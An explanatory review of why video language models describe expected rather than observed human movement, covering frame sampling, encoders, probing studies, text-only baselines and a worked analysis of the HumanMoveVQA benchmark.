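# When video language models describe human movement from expectation: causes, tests and measured rates

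## What the model receives and what counts as a grounding failure

A video language model is a language model that also takes video, usually as sampled frames turned into vectors, and answers in text. A common fault of these models is to describe the movement that usually happens in a scene instead of the movement in the clip. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off a clip of a platform dive just before the diver entered the water and asked for a description of the sequence of actions. One answer correctly describes the diver standing on the edge, bending the knees, swinging the arms back, jumping, flipping and twisting, but then adds "finally entering the water with minimal splash", which no frame shows. A second description ends with the diver in mid-air, and Chen and colleagues count it as correct.

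The sentence is false as a description of the clip, though it is a good forecast, since the diver almost certainly reached the water a moment later. It is a motion hallucination, which is a statement that a person made a movement that the clip does not show.

### From clip to sentence

A clip reaches the language model in a much reduced form. Software first picks out frames. Chen and colleagues took 32 at even intervals from each clip, while Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives a default of one frame per second and warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. A vision encoder, a neural network for images or video, turns the frames into vectors. A connector then converts these vectors into a form that the language model accepts as input. With x for the frames, E for the encoder and C for the connector, the language model receives

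z = C(E(x))

and nothing else of the clip. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, describe connectors that range from a single linear map to modules that boil many vectors down to a few. Stronger compression saves memory and computing time, but it can remove brief events and small objects before the language model gets anything at all. In Gemini's default mode each frame becomes 258 units of input, or 66 at the low resolution setting.

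The vectors from the video and those from the question go into the language model together, and it produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *VideoLatent* (2026) writes this in the standard way. For a clip v, a question q and an answer Y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

P(Y | v, q) = P(y₁ | v, q) × P(y₂ | y₁, v, q) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, v, q) × …

After the first word, the model predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so the unfinished sentence is part of the input. After "a series of flips and twists in mid-air, and finally", a water entry is a likely continuation almost regardless of what the frames show. Evidence from still images is consistent with this. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) compared a model's word probabilities with and without the image over 5,000 captions, and the difference shrank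 as the captions grew longer.

A tester needs to know what input the model received. Gemini processes the soundtrack as well as the frames, so an audible splash would be evidence of a water entry even if the frames were removed. Several recent Gemini models also have a mode in which the model selects which parts of the timeline to load, so two runs on the same clip may use different frames.

### Prior and grounding

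The prior is what the model expects before looking at the clip, learned from text and from earlier images and videos. The part of it that the question alone brings up is P(y | q), the probability of an answer y given the question and no video. *Residual Decoding* (2026), a paper on still images, shows that this quantity amounts to an average: how probable the output is across all the pictures that might have come with the text. Once the clip is there, the probability becomes P(y | v, q). The ratio of the two isolates what the clip contributes, and taking logarithms turns it into a subtraction:

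log P(y | v, q) − log P(y | q)

In an invented example, a model is asked "What does the man do with the chair?" Without any video, it gives "sits on it" a probability of 0.90. The clip shows him carrying the chair out of the room. If the probability falls to 0.05 with the clip, the difference in natural logarithms is about −2.9. If it falls only to 0.88, the difference is about −0.02, and the clip has had almost no influence on the answer.

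An answer is grounded when it depends on what the clip shows and would change if the clip showed something else. A description is prior-driven when its content comes from the model's prior expectations rather than the clip, even if the description is true.

Researchers measure a model's dependence on visual input in different ways. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) computes, for each token, how far the distribution over possible next tokens shifts when the visual input is absent. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which a tester may not have. Without that access, a tester can compare finished answers with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does. That paper treats the result as a proxy, because a single output cannot show whether the image influenced it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues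 (2026) found that the models they tested described images nobody had supplied, in detail and without any sign of doubt, and that these descriptions read just like those of real images.

Removing the clip can still mislead in both directions. If the man in the example does sit down, the prior for that answer was already 0.90, so the clip can barely change the output of even a perfectly grounded model, and the score stays near zero. Asadi and colleagues hold that a system whose outputs do not shift without the visual input is by definition not grounded in it. That standard is fair for a large set of clips with varied answers, but too harsh for a single answer on which the clip and the prior agree.

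The diver example has the opposite problem. A request to describe the sequence of actions doesn't mention a pool, so without the clip the model is unlikely to write about water, and the subtraction gives a large number. Yet the clip does not show the diver entering the water. It shows the platform and the somersaults, which make the entry a likely next step in the description. The useful comparison here is between the full clip v and the cut clip v′. If "enters the water" is about as probable under both, that claim is ungrounded, even though the knees, arms and flips in the same sentence may all be based on the frames. Grounding is therefore best judged claim by claim.

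### Four cases to keep apart

The examples below are made up, apart from the dive.

| Case | What the clip shows | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A man crosses a kitchen, stumbles, and opens the fridge | "A man walks to the fridge and opens it" |
| Misperception | A woman sits down | "A woman stands up" |
| Prior-driven error | A man rests a hand on a chair and walks on | "A man sits down on a chair" |
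| Prior-driven guess that is right | A complete dive | "The diver enters the water", word for word as for the cut clip |

The omission contains no false statement, so a count of false statements misses it. *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) handles this by checking captions against a list of events and counting missing events separately from incorrect and invented ones, though it then combines the incorrect and invented events into one hallucination rate. The cause of an omission is harder to determine. The stumble may have fallen between two frames, or the connector may have compressed it away. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *NOAH* that the prior can also be responsible. They spliced a clip from one video into another and made it at least an eighth as long as the video around it, so that frame sampling would not skip it. Many captions still left it out. However, the openly available models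 in their test also omitted more than half of the videos' own events, so brevity probably explains some of this.

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in video language models, gives a simple rule for classifying false statements, using the example "The person is standing up". If the clip shows a change between sitting and standing and the model gets it wrong, for instance by reversing it, the survey classes the error as a distortion. If the clip shows no such change, the survey classes it as a fabrication, driven by the prior or by some cue outside the picture. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the clip and the sentence, but for the same reason it cannot reliably identify the cause. A model may reverse a movement because people in that setting usually get up, which would make the distortion prior-driven too. It may also invent a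 movement because two actions look much alike in a handful of frames, or because of a sound.

Other researchers therefore design their tests to separate errors by cause. Chen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by expectation from errors caused by similarity. To test for similarity errors, they pair clips from the same source video that look nearly identical, only one of which contains the action. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) likewise lists conflict with prior knowledge and lack of capability as separate causes. A false answer alone is weak evidence that a model relied on a prior. The evidence is stronger if the errors favor the expected action, and stronger still if they become more frequent as that action becomes more predictable.

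The description of the complete dive contains no error that would reveal a guess. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with still images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, because a right answer may be indistinguishable from a guess when a picture agrees with the usual facts. They therefore also used altered pictures that break an expectation, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings, and sorted the answers into correct, prior-following and other. GPT-5 (2025) was right on 78.3% of the ordinary pictures and 46.7% of the altered ones. Some of its right answers on the ordinary pictures were probably guesses. The prompts first reminded the model of the usual fact, which likely made the gap wider than a neutral question would. A right guess still matters to anyone who relies on the description, because the model may give the same description when a diver lands flat.

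### Why human movement is a hard case

The objects and rooms in a video help predict what people are doing. Chen and colleagues counted the labelled actions in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities at home. Of the actions involving a chair, 97% were sitting in it, and of those involving a television, 89% were watching it. Rooms are less predictive. Cooking made up only 4% of the actions in kitchens, though that is about six times its share across all rooms. On ordinary home footage, a model could therefore answer from the objects alone and be right much of the time.

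The visual evidence against a guess based on the furniture is small and brief. Sitting down differs from leaning on the back of a chair by a bend at the hips and knees that may last a second, while the chair and the room are visible in every frame. Sampling and compression can lose this kind of detail.

The captions that models learn from mostly leave out where a person went, in which direction and with what turns. Gera, Sardari and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMoveVQA*, point out that "a person playing tennis" covers both a sideways sprint to reach a ball and a slow approach to the net. A model can produce that caption by recognising the racket and court, without identifying the movement.

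### The order of work for a tester

The easiest test, and the first to run, is to remove the video, blank it or shuffle its frames, and check which answers stay the same. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, did this on six sets of video questions and found accuracy well above chance with no video at all, so a good score on those questions is poor evidence of grounding. They warn that such a result does not identify its cause, which may be a prior, a badly built question or a test item in the training data.

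In a conflict clip, which the tester chooses or cuts, the expected action is absent, so the frames support a different answer from the prior. Each conflict clip must be paired with a clip in which the action does happen, or a model that always answers no would pass.

The questions in both of these tests usually name the movement. A request for a free description does not, so in the third step the model describes the clip, and the tester checks each claim against the clip and looks for anything the description left out. The next step covers judgements of how well a movement was done, such as "minimal splash". A tester can compare these with expert scores or with a kinematic measurement, which is a number taken from the body's movement, such as a joint angle.

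Rates from different models and tasks are worth comparing only when it is clear which clips and which form of question produced each number. Any change to the model or its input calls for repeating the same tests on ordinary clips as well as conflict clips, because a model that has stopped reporting water entries in dives cut before the entry may also have stopped reporting them in complete dives.

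## Why expectation wins over the movement in the clip

Suppose a man rests a hand on a chair and walks on, and a model writes that he sits down. The language model may never have received information about the movement in a form it could use, so its prior expectation filled the gap. Or it may have received that information, but the prior outweighed it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an encoding failure and the second a prior override.

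Both explanations lead to the same wrong sentence, and both imply more errors when the expected action is more predictable. The link that Chen and colleagues found between co-occurrence and error therefore does not favor either explanation.

Researchers can test these explanations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a fact about the clip, such as whether it is playing backwards, from the network's internal vectors. If the signal is missing, probes should do little better than chance at every stage, and no change to the later layers can help. If the prior overrides the signal, probes should succeed at early stages, and strengthening the signal in later layers should restore the right answer. Neither result is conclusive by itself, because the model may not use information that a probe detects, and a probe may fail only because it is too simple.

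### What the frames leave out

The average clip in Chen and colleagues' benchmark lasts 8.29 seconds. If a model takes 32 frames from it, the frames are about 0.26 seconds apart, so a man who takes a second to sit down is caught in the act in about four of them. In a one-minute clip, the same 32 frames are 1.9 seconds apart. A one-second movement that starts at a random moment has only a 53% chance of being captured at all, and it can never appear in two frames. According to *The Escalator Problem* (2025), a paper on AI for accessibility, a model that takes 64 frames from a five-minute video gets roughly one every five seconds.

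Viewers can sometimes infer a movement that falls between frames. If one frame shows the man standing and the next shows him seated, he evidently sat down. A stumble or an extra repetition of an exercise may leave no such trace. *FastBench* (2026) describes FPS-Bench, a benchmark that uses human annotations to find the lowest frame rate at which someone can verify each answer.

More frames help only up to a point. *Moment-Video* (2026), a test on very brief events, ran four models at 1, 5, 8 and 16 frames per second. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 26.9% correct at 1 frame per second to 38.3% at 5, then fell to 36.6% at 16. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model from Alibaba, gained less than two points over the whole range. Two people checked 300 questions and judged that the frames sampled at 8 per second contained enough evidence to answer 278 to 291 of them, depending on the model. The openly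 available models still answered only 21.2% to 31.6% of those correctly, so missing frames account for only a small part of their errors.

The result for tennis is similar but weaker. *Enhancing Sports Strategy with Video Analytics and Data Mining* (2025) tested VideoLLaMA2 on identifying the sequence of events in a clip. Increasing the input from 8 frames to 32 improved the model's score, but giving it every frame did not improve the score further. The model had been trained on only 8 frames at a time, so it may have been unable to use so many.

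The spacing of the frames matters as well as their number. *OmniSenMo* (2026), a paper on a model that reads human motion from five kinds of sensor, compared five consecutive frames with five spread across the whole action. Probes recovered the body's pose more accurately from the consecutive frames and the name of the action more accurately from the spread-out ones. Video language models usually get spread-out frames, which suit naming an activity better than describing how the body moved.

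### What the encoder and connector leave out

Many vision encoders process each frame separately. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, show what follows for the direction of time. If f turns a single frame into vectors, the encoder's output for a clip is

E(x) = [f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x_N)]

Playing a clip of a person sitting down backwards shows the person standing up, but it produces exactly the same vectors in the opposite order. A later part of the model has to compare the frames to tell the two movements apart.

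Sethuraman and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier model in the Qwen family. Its encoder merges neighboring frames in pairs, using filters so similar that the result is close to an average. None of the encoder's 32 layers then passes information between pairs. A probe for camera motion (panning left or right, zooming in or out) reached 39.3% accuracy at the encoder's output, where chance was 25%, and did no better at any later stage. Camera motion matters for describing people because a person who walks while the camera follows may stay in the middle of the picture.

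That result is consistent with a missing motion signal, but the signal may be present at first. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) probed the layers of the Qwen2.5-VL encoder and found that camera motion was easiest to read at a fairly early layer and harder to read in later ones.

Other encoders process frames together and retain much more information about movement. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. It tested them on videos of irreversible events, for which people score 89.2%. Probes on three encoders that work mainly frame by frame scored between 49.5% and 50.7%, which is chance level. Probes on the larger of two V-JEPA encoders, which learn from video alone by predicting hidden parts of it, scored 88.8%.

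The connector between the encoder and the language model can then lose what the encoder has kept. Han and colleagues connected InternVideo2, a video encoder whose probe scored 81.1%, to a language model in several ways. With a Q-Former, a connector that combines the visual vectors into a fixed number of new ones, the model's answers stayed near chance even after training on the task. With a simple connector that kept every time step separate, accuracy was 95.1%. Compression over time mattered most when the number of vectors was tightly limited. With 256 vectors for the whole clip, keeping all 16 time steps gave 92.0% accuracy, while merging them into four gave 78.8%, even though the merged version kept more detail within each step.

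Han and colleagues measured 50.7% accuracy for playing direction in the Qwen2.5-VL encoder, while Sethuraman and colleagues measured 73.1%. They used different clips, but the gap is probably due mainly to their probes. Han and colleagues' probe pools the vectors without regard to order, so it can detect direction only if individual vectors carry it. Sethuraman and colleagues gave their probe the vectors as a sequence, so it could compare them itself. *V-JEPA-LM* reports a similar effect for SigLIP, an encoder that learns by matching images with captions. A probe with access to the order of the frames read the direction correctly 65.3% of the time, although no single vector contains it. Any claim that an encoder represents a movement should therefore include a description of the probe.

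### What captions teach

Training captions that name only the activity can leave details of the movement out of an encoder's output. One common way to train an encoder is to reward it for matching each clip with its caption. If a man walks left in one clip and right in its mirror image, "a man walks down the street" fits both equally well. *V-JEPA-LM* proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that an encoder can then reach the lowest possible training error even if the part of its output used to match captions is identical for both clips.

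Results from InternVideo2 suggest that this happens in practice. The 81.1% above comes from the version of the encoder not yet trained to match video with language. After that stage of training, the same kind of probe scored 49.5%.

Captions also affect whether the language model learns to use the movement that the encoder has kept. A caption or question mentions only a few features of its clip, and once the model gets those right, training does not push it to use the rest. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a widely used training set, depend on the direction of a movement.

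The problem is older than language models. Earlier action classifiers assigned each clip one label from a fixed list, and *MotionSight* (2025) notes that such simple labels limited what a system could learn about motion. A classifier could often find the right label from the background or the objects. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi et al., 2019) described this scene bias. The Mimetics dataset, from the same year, tested it with clips of people miming actions without the usual objects or surroundings, and classifiers that did well on ordinary clips did badly on these. Video language models also have expectations that the language model learned from text.

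### What the model expects without seeing anything

*How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?* (Li, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) measured part of this text-based prior by having five language models control an animated 3D figure. The models received no images, only 20 written instructions, such as looking down to check the time on a wristwatch. For each instruction, a model first wrote a plan in steps. It then chose a position for every body part at every step from a fixed list. The options for an elbow, for example, included straight, slightly bent and bent to 90 degrees.

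Human raters gave GPT-4o's plans an average of 4.68 out of 5, and even those of the weakest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored 3.50. The positions were much less accurate. Under the most structured way of asking, the best model chose the same position as the human annotators 73.5% of the time and the worst 52.6%. Accuracy was especially poor for the upper arm. Raters gave the best model's animations 3.29 out of 5, against 4.57 for animations made from the annotators' positions.

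These models were more accurate about the usual order of a movement than about the exact position of the body. A description such as "he bends his knees, swings his arms back and jumps" is therefore weak evidence of grounding, because a model could write it without any video. A correct statement about how far the left elbow bends is stronger evidence. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well be more accurate about positions too.

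In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the broader question of what training on text contributes to vision. They trained language models from scratch on different kinds of text, attached a vision encoder to each, and tested the resulting models on 16 sets of questions, mostly about still images. Text rich in reasoning, such as code and mathematics, improved the models' reasoning about pictures, and adding more of this text kept improving it. Text describing the visible world also helped, but the gain soon leveled off. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and on the later training with images.

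If the same holds for video, a better language model will be better at guessing what happened in a clip, but not much better at seeing the movement. Its guesses would then be right more often and harder to recognize as guesses.

### Where the evidence takes effect

The claim that expectation overrides the visual evidence depends on what happens to that evidence inside the language model. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, traced this by blocking information from passing between chosen parts of the input, one group of layers at a time, and measuring how much the answers worsened. Their main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model that they had trained further on video questions. In the early and middle layers, the model compares frames with one another. The results then pass to the words of the question and, in the middle and late layers, to the position where the answer begins.

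Blocking the comparison of frames in the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on pairs of opposite actions by 24.1% among questions the model had previously answered correctly. In one example, the model changed its answer from "stand up" to "sit on a chair". Without the comparison, it still wrote a confident and plausible description. This is what one would expect if the information about movement were missing, although here the frames still contained it and only the step that combines it was blocked.

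Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, looked at what happens later. They gave three models 50 clips, each played forwards and backwards, with questions such as whether the person is moving downwards. At each layer they compared the vector h at the last position of the input, from which the model predicts its answer:

difference = ‖h_forward − h_reversed‖ / ‖h_forward‖

In all three models, the difference was small in the early layers, peaked past the middle and then shrank towards the output. The peak was much lower for questions unrelated to time, such as whether the scene was indoors. In one example, the reversed clip made the correct answer more probable in the middle layers, but later layers undid the increase.

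The shrinking difference does not prove an override. A model that answers "yes" to both versions will end with similar vectors, so part of the decline reflects the wrong answer. Shin and colleagues also found that blocking the last position's access to the rest of the input did the most harm near the peak, but this cut off the question as well as the video. They got better evidence by taking the difference at its peak and adding it back in later layers. All three models improved at questions about time without retraining, which could not have happened if the signal had been missing.

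Sethuraman and colleagues also describe a loss of information inside the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe for playing direction scored 67.9% at layer 9 but 51.4% at layer 18, and they conclude that learned expectations had overridden the signal. However, their probe read the last video vector. If Qwen2.5-VL works like the model in *Map the Flow*, the information may have moved to the question and the answer position by layer 18, where this probe would not detect it.

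The paper's tests with leading prompts are more persuasive, though they cover only this one model. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. The video received up to 70.6% of the attention in a layer with a neutral prompt, but at most 35.2% with a prompt that suggested an answer. Replacing the video with random noise shifted the model's predictions for the next word by 1.98 with neutral prompts and 0.10 with leading ones, on a scale where 0 means no change. The video was the same in both cases, so the wording alone had removed nearly all of its influence.

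A right answer can also appear and then disappear when a model processes a still image. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PostAlign*, tracked word probabilities through the layers of LLaVA-1.5, an older image model. For one picture of a vase, the probability of "vase" dropped sharply after layer 25 and ended up lower than the probabilities of words for things not in the picture. They also removed the images from 500 examples and found that 89.2% of the invented words overlapped with those the model produced when it had the image. The inventions evidently came from the prior, but this result doesn't show whether the visual signal was missing or overridden.

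*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which also works mainly with still images, shows that attention is a poor guide to grounding. In one case, attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. Across a set of wrong answers, the layer with the most attention to the image favored the correct answer only 7.7% of the time. The layer where attention was spread most smoothly over the image favored it 43% of the time, which Cao and colleagues interpret as the correct answer briefly resurfacing. But these were yes-or-no questions, so a layer that favored yes or no at random would be right about as often.

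### Longer text and longer reasoning

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* found that an image influences each new word less as its caption grows. Some of this decline is harmless because the caption already carries information from the image. Once it contains the word "somersault", for example, the next word is easier to predict without the image. The decline becomes a problem when the text makes something likely that the clip does not show, as with the diver's entry into the water.

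Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text might weaken the video's influence in the same way. It might also help, if the model uses it to check one frame after another. The layer studies above mostly examine the start of a short answer, so they don't settle the question. Lee and colleagues tried step-by-step prompts, along with grids and other visual aids, on clips of moving shapes. The best combination reached 34.7%, where chance was 25%, so reasoning prompts did little for a model that was already failing at the task. Cao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that measuring attention alone would be enough. A more direct test is to run the same conflict clips with long and short reasoning and compare the errors.

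### A signal that never becomes words

Besides a missing signal or an override, a model may fail because it has not learned to connect the direction it encodes with the words for it. Lee and colleagues reach this conclusion about LLaVA-Video-7B. Each clip in their test shows one object moving left, right, up or down, and the model picks the direction from four options in random order. Probes recovered the direction almost perfectly at the encoder, after the connector and at the position from which the model answers, but the model's own answers were right 27.6% of the time. A strong prior is unlikely to explain the errors, because nothing about a shape such as a yellow circle makes leftward movement more likely than rightward.

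*V-JEPA-LM* reports a similar gap for playback speed, using clips the model had not trained on. It also compares two encoders on the same set of questions and shows that much depends on the choice. With V-JEPA, probes read the speed well from the encoder, but the model answered at chance and gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. With SigLIP, probes could barely read the speed at any stage.

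| Study | Model or encoder | What the probe looked for | Chance | At the encoder | Inside the language model | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethuraman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Camera motion | 25% | 39.3% | 34.2% | 15.3% (six options, chance 16.7%) |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Playing direction | 50% | 73.1% | 53.0% | No matching figure |
| *Which Way Did It Move?* | LLaVA-Video-7B | Direction of a moving shape | 25% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 27.6% |
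| *V-JEPA-LM* | V-JEPA | Playback speed | 33.3% | 86.7% | 47–54% | 33.7% |
| *V-JEPA-LM* | SigLIP | Playback speed | 33.3% | 36.4% | Below 40% | Below 40% |

No single explanation covers every model or every kind of movement in the table. The signal seems to be missing for camera motion in Qwen2.5-VL and for speed in SigLIP. For the shapes in LLaVA-Video and the speed in V-JEPA, the model seems to have the signal but be unable to describe it. The rows can't be used to rank the models because the clips, probes and positions differ.

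On ordinary footage of people, a movement signal that the model cannot connect with words would be easy to mistake for one that expectation overrides. If a model cannot connect a bend at the hips with the words "sits down", it will base its description on the chair and the room, though a probe will still find the bend. Shin and colleagues' intervention helps to separate the two cases. Adding the signal back improved their models without retraining, so those models must already have some connection between the signal and the words. Lee and colleagues' model, by contrast, needed training on examples of direction before it could answer.

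Most of this evidence comes from openly available models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, because outsiders cannot probe systems such as Gemini. The probes tested for camera motion, playback direction, shapes and speed, but not for a particular movement of the body. A closer test would take a model that confuses sitting down with leaning on a chair, show it clips of both, and probe for the bend at the hips and knees. Researchers could then strengthen that signal and ask for the description again to see whether the model can use it.

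## Testing by removing or altering the video

A tester can remove or change the video and ask the same question again, even without access to the model's internals. The tests in this section begin with no video and end with a video that shows only movement.

Before altering a clip, a tester should run the original several times. Many models answer the same question differently across runs, so a change after an alteration means little unless it is larger than the variation between identical runs. The tester should also write down in advance whether and how the alteration changes the correct answer. For example, reversing a clip turns sitting down into standing up but doesn't change the number of jumping jacks.

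### The question without the video

To measure a text-only baseline, the tester gives the model the questions and answer options without frames, soundtrack or subtitles, and records its accuracy. A baseline above chance means that the model can answer some of the questions without the video, though it may still use the video when it has one. If accuracy is higher with the video, the model used something in it, but this could be a piece of furniture or a pose in one frame rather than the movement.

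The wording of the prompt affects the baseline score without video. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three sets of questions about still images without the images. The model scored higher on all three sets when the prompt didn't mention the missing image than when it said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, this held in 23 of 30 subjects, with the reverse in five. Explicitly asking for a guess can therefore understate how well a model can answer from the questions alone. Removing the video without mentioning it also keeps the prompt the same as in the run with video. Refusals need a separate count, because a model that points out the missing video is behaving well but is scored as wrong.

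Asking a model the same question repeatedly without the video measures its prior. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. The model reported diseases more often than normal results, so a model's prior does not always favor the most ordinary outcome. The same method would work for "What does the man do with the chair?", where the share of runs that answer "sits on it" estimates P(y | q). With 200 runs, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.

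### A worked example: HumanMoveVQA

HumanMoveVQA, from June 2026, tests whether models can follow where a person goes and which way they turn. Gera and colleagues generated 10,203 multiple-choice questions about 97 videos from the existing collections EMDB, RICH and EgoBody. Software first reconstructed the person's body in three dimensions and separated their movement from the camera's. A program then divided that movement into events, such as a move to the left or a clockwise turn, and inserted them into question templates. Left and right mean the person's own left and right in the first frame.

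The table gives the accuracy of Gemini-3-Flash on the EMDB part, in percent, with shortened versions of typical questions.

| Category | Typical question | Chance | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the person move left at any point? | 50.0 | 80.4 | 60.1 |
| Comparative | Which happens more often, moving left or right? | 33.3 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Dominant | What is the main turning direction? | 33.3 | 42.7 | 48.2 |
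| Numerical | How many times does the person move left? | 25.0 | 28.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordering | After the person moves left, what happens next? | 25.0 | 29.0 | 38.0 |
| Temporal | What is the first movement in the second quarter? | 25.0 | 43.6 | 29.1 |
| Trajectory affordance | Where does the person end up, relative to the start? | 25.0 | 32.3 | 28.0 |

Because the number of options varies, Gera and colleagues rescale the accuracy in each category so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. The chance-normalised score is the average over the seven categories:

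Score = (1/7) × Σ 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

For Existence, this gives 100 × (80.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60.8 with video and 20.3 without. Across all seven categories, Gemini-3-Flash scores 16.3 with video and 8.5 without. GPT-4o scores 6.8 with video. People score 78.7 on a small sample with one question of each type per video.

GPT-4o thus scored lower with video than Gemini did without it. This does not show that GPT-4o ignored the video, because the text-only run used only Gemini, and GPT-4o might have scored even lower without the clips. Measuring how much a model relies on video requires a text-only score from the same model.

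The average also doesn't show how unevenly the video helped across categories. Existence accounts for 8.7 of Gemini's 16.3 points, and Existence and Temporal together account for the entire advantage of having the video. In the other five categories, normalised scores were on average about one point lower with the video than without it. The gain in Existence is not clear evidence that the model followed a movement, because some of those questions ask whether there is walking in the video, and a model can answer that from one frame.

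EMDB is small, with 786 questions on 11 videos, though the category counts add up to 776. The nine-point deficit in Ordering is nine questions out of 100. The other two parts are larger, and their results are in the paper's appendix.

| Part | Videos | Questions | Gemini-3-Flash with video | Gemini-3-Flash, text only | GPT-4o with video | People (small sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMDB | 11 | 786 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 78.7 |
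| RICH | 32 | 2,220 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 79.0 |
| EgoBody | 54 | 7,197 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 79.1 |

For Gemini with video on RICH, the paper's running text gives 16.34, but the category results average 16.7.

Gemini's results by category on RICH suggest that the questions do contain language clues a model can exploit, although Gera and colleagues take the near-zero baseline as confirmation that they don't. Without video, Gemini answered 32.6% of the Ordering questions and 15.0% of the Numerical ones correctly, where chance is 25% for both. These opposite deviations largely cancel out in the average. Ordering is also above chance and Numerical below it on EMDB and EgoBody. A score far below chance is also a pattern, and may mean the model favoured particular wrong numbers or declined to answer.

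On Ordering, Gemini did better without the video in all three parts. On EgoBody, it scored 33.1% without the video and 27.1% with it over 656 questions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. One of the paper's examples asks what happens after a person leans to the right. The correct answer is that the person leans to the left, which a model could guess because a body that leans one way usually comes back.

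Judging by the human scores, even careful viewers miss about a fifth of what the scale measures. Some of these misses may be errors in the answer key, which depends on the reconstructed tracks and fixed thresholds. For example, a shift of up to 10 centimetres counts as no movement.

A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark may also miss patterns that training would expose. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. When a video model has been trained on a benchmark's templates, as in the HumanMoveVQA fine-tuning experiments, the fair baseline is a text-only model with the same training.

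### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

A model given no image may describe one as well as choose an answer. Asadi and colleagues tested this with 200 open questions in 20 subject areas. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described absent images in more than 60% of cases on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark prompts, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. A tester who adds "look carefully at the video and choose the best answer" may therefore encourage the fault being tested.

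Asadi and colleagues also divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. It averaged 70% to 80% for four models on six sets of questions, two of them about videos. This ratio exaggerates the contribution of the text because both accuracies include lucky guesses. For Gemini-3-Flash on the Existence questions in EMDB, the ratio is 60.1 / 80.4, or 75%. With the chance-normalised figures, it is 20.3 / 60.8, or 33%.

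One remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. Applied to three sets of questions and three models, this rule removed 74% to 77% of the questions, partly because some guesses were correct by luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 58% of questions (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58), even when the text contains no clue to the answer.

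The rule also leaves only questions on which every model's guess was wrong. A model that repeats its guess when it has the image then scores zero. On one set of microscopy questions with five options, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected by chance. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the filtered scores to compare the chosen models, not as absolute measures. A safer method would be to run each question many times without the video and discard only those that a model gets right clearly more often than chance.

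*Mirage Probes* suggests that two processes produce such answers. The model may answer from the wording alone, or it may form a false internal picture and answer as if that picture had been supplied. The paper's evidence comes from still images. It rephrased each question four times and looked for cases in which one version produced nearly the same response with and without the image, while another led the model to respond that it could not answer without the image. Simple probes on the language model's internal vectors could distinguish the two kinds of case, most clearly on radiology questions whose wording contained few clues.

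The paper offers the two processes as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions to remove clues will reduce the first kind of error but not the second. A text-only baseline detects both kinds of error but cannot distinguish them.

Some question sets are harder to answer without the video. *LEMON* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recorded university lectures. On questions about what a lecture shows and explains, accuracy fell when the models got only the question and its options, and Yu and colleagues conclude that background knowledge was not enough. While building the set, they ran a model with and without the sound or subtitles and revised or discarded questions that did not depend on the sound or subtitles.

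The result shows that a benchmark can be made harder to answer by guessing. It is weaker evidence about whether models use the images, because the test removed video, sound and subtitles together. In addition, much of what a lecture video shows is text on a slide, which a model can read from one frame.

### Blank and damaged frames

Replacing every frame with a blank one removes the video's content but keeps its length and format. If the model's answer stays the same, the model did not need that content to produce it. If the answer changes, the cause is less clear, because probably few training videos consist entirely of blank frames and the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

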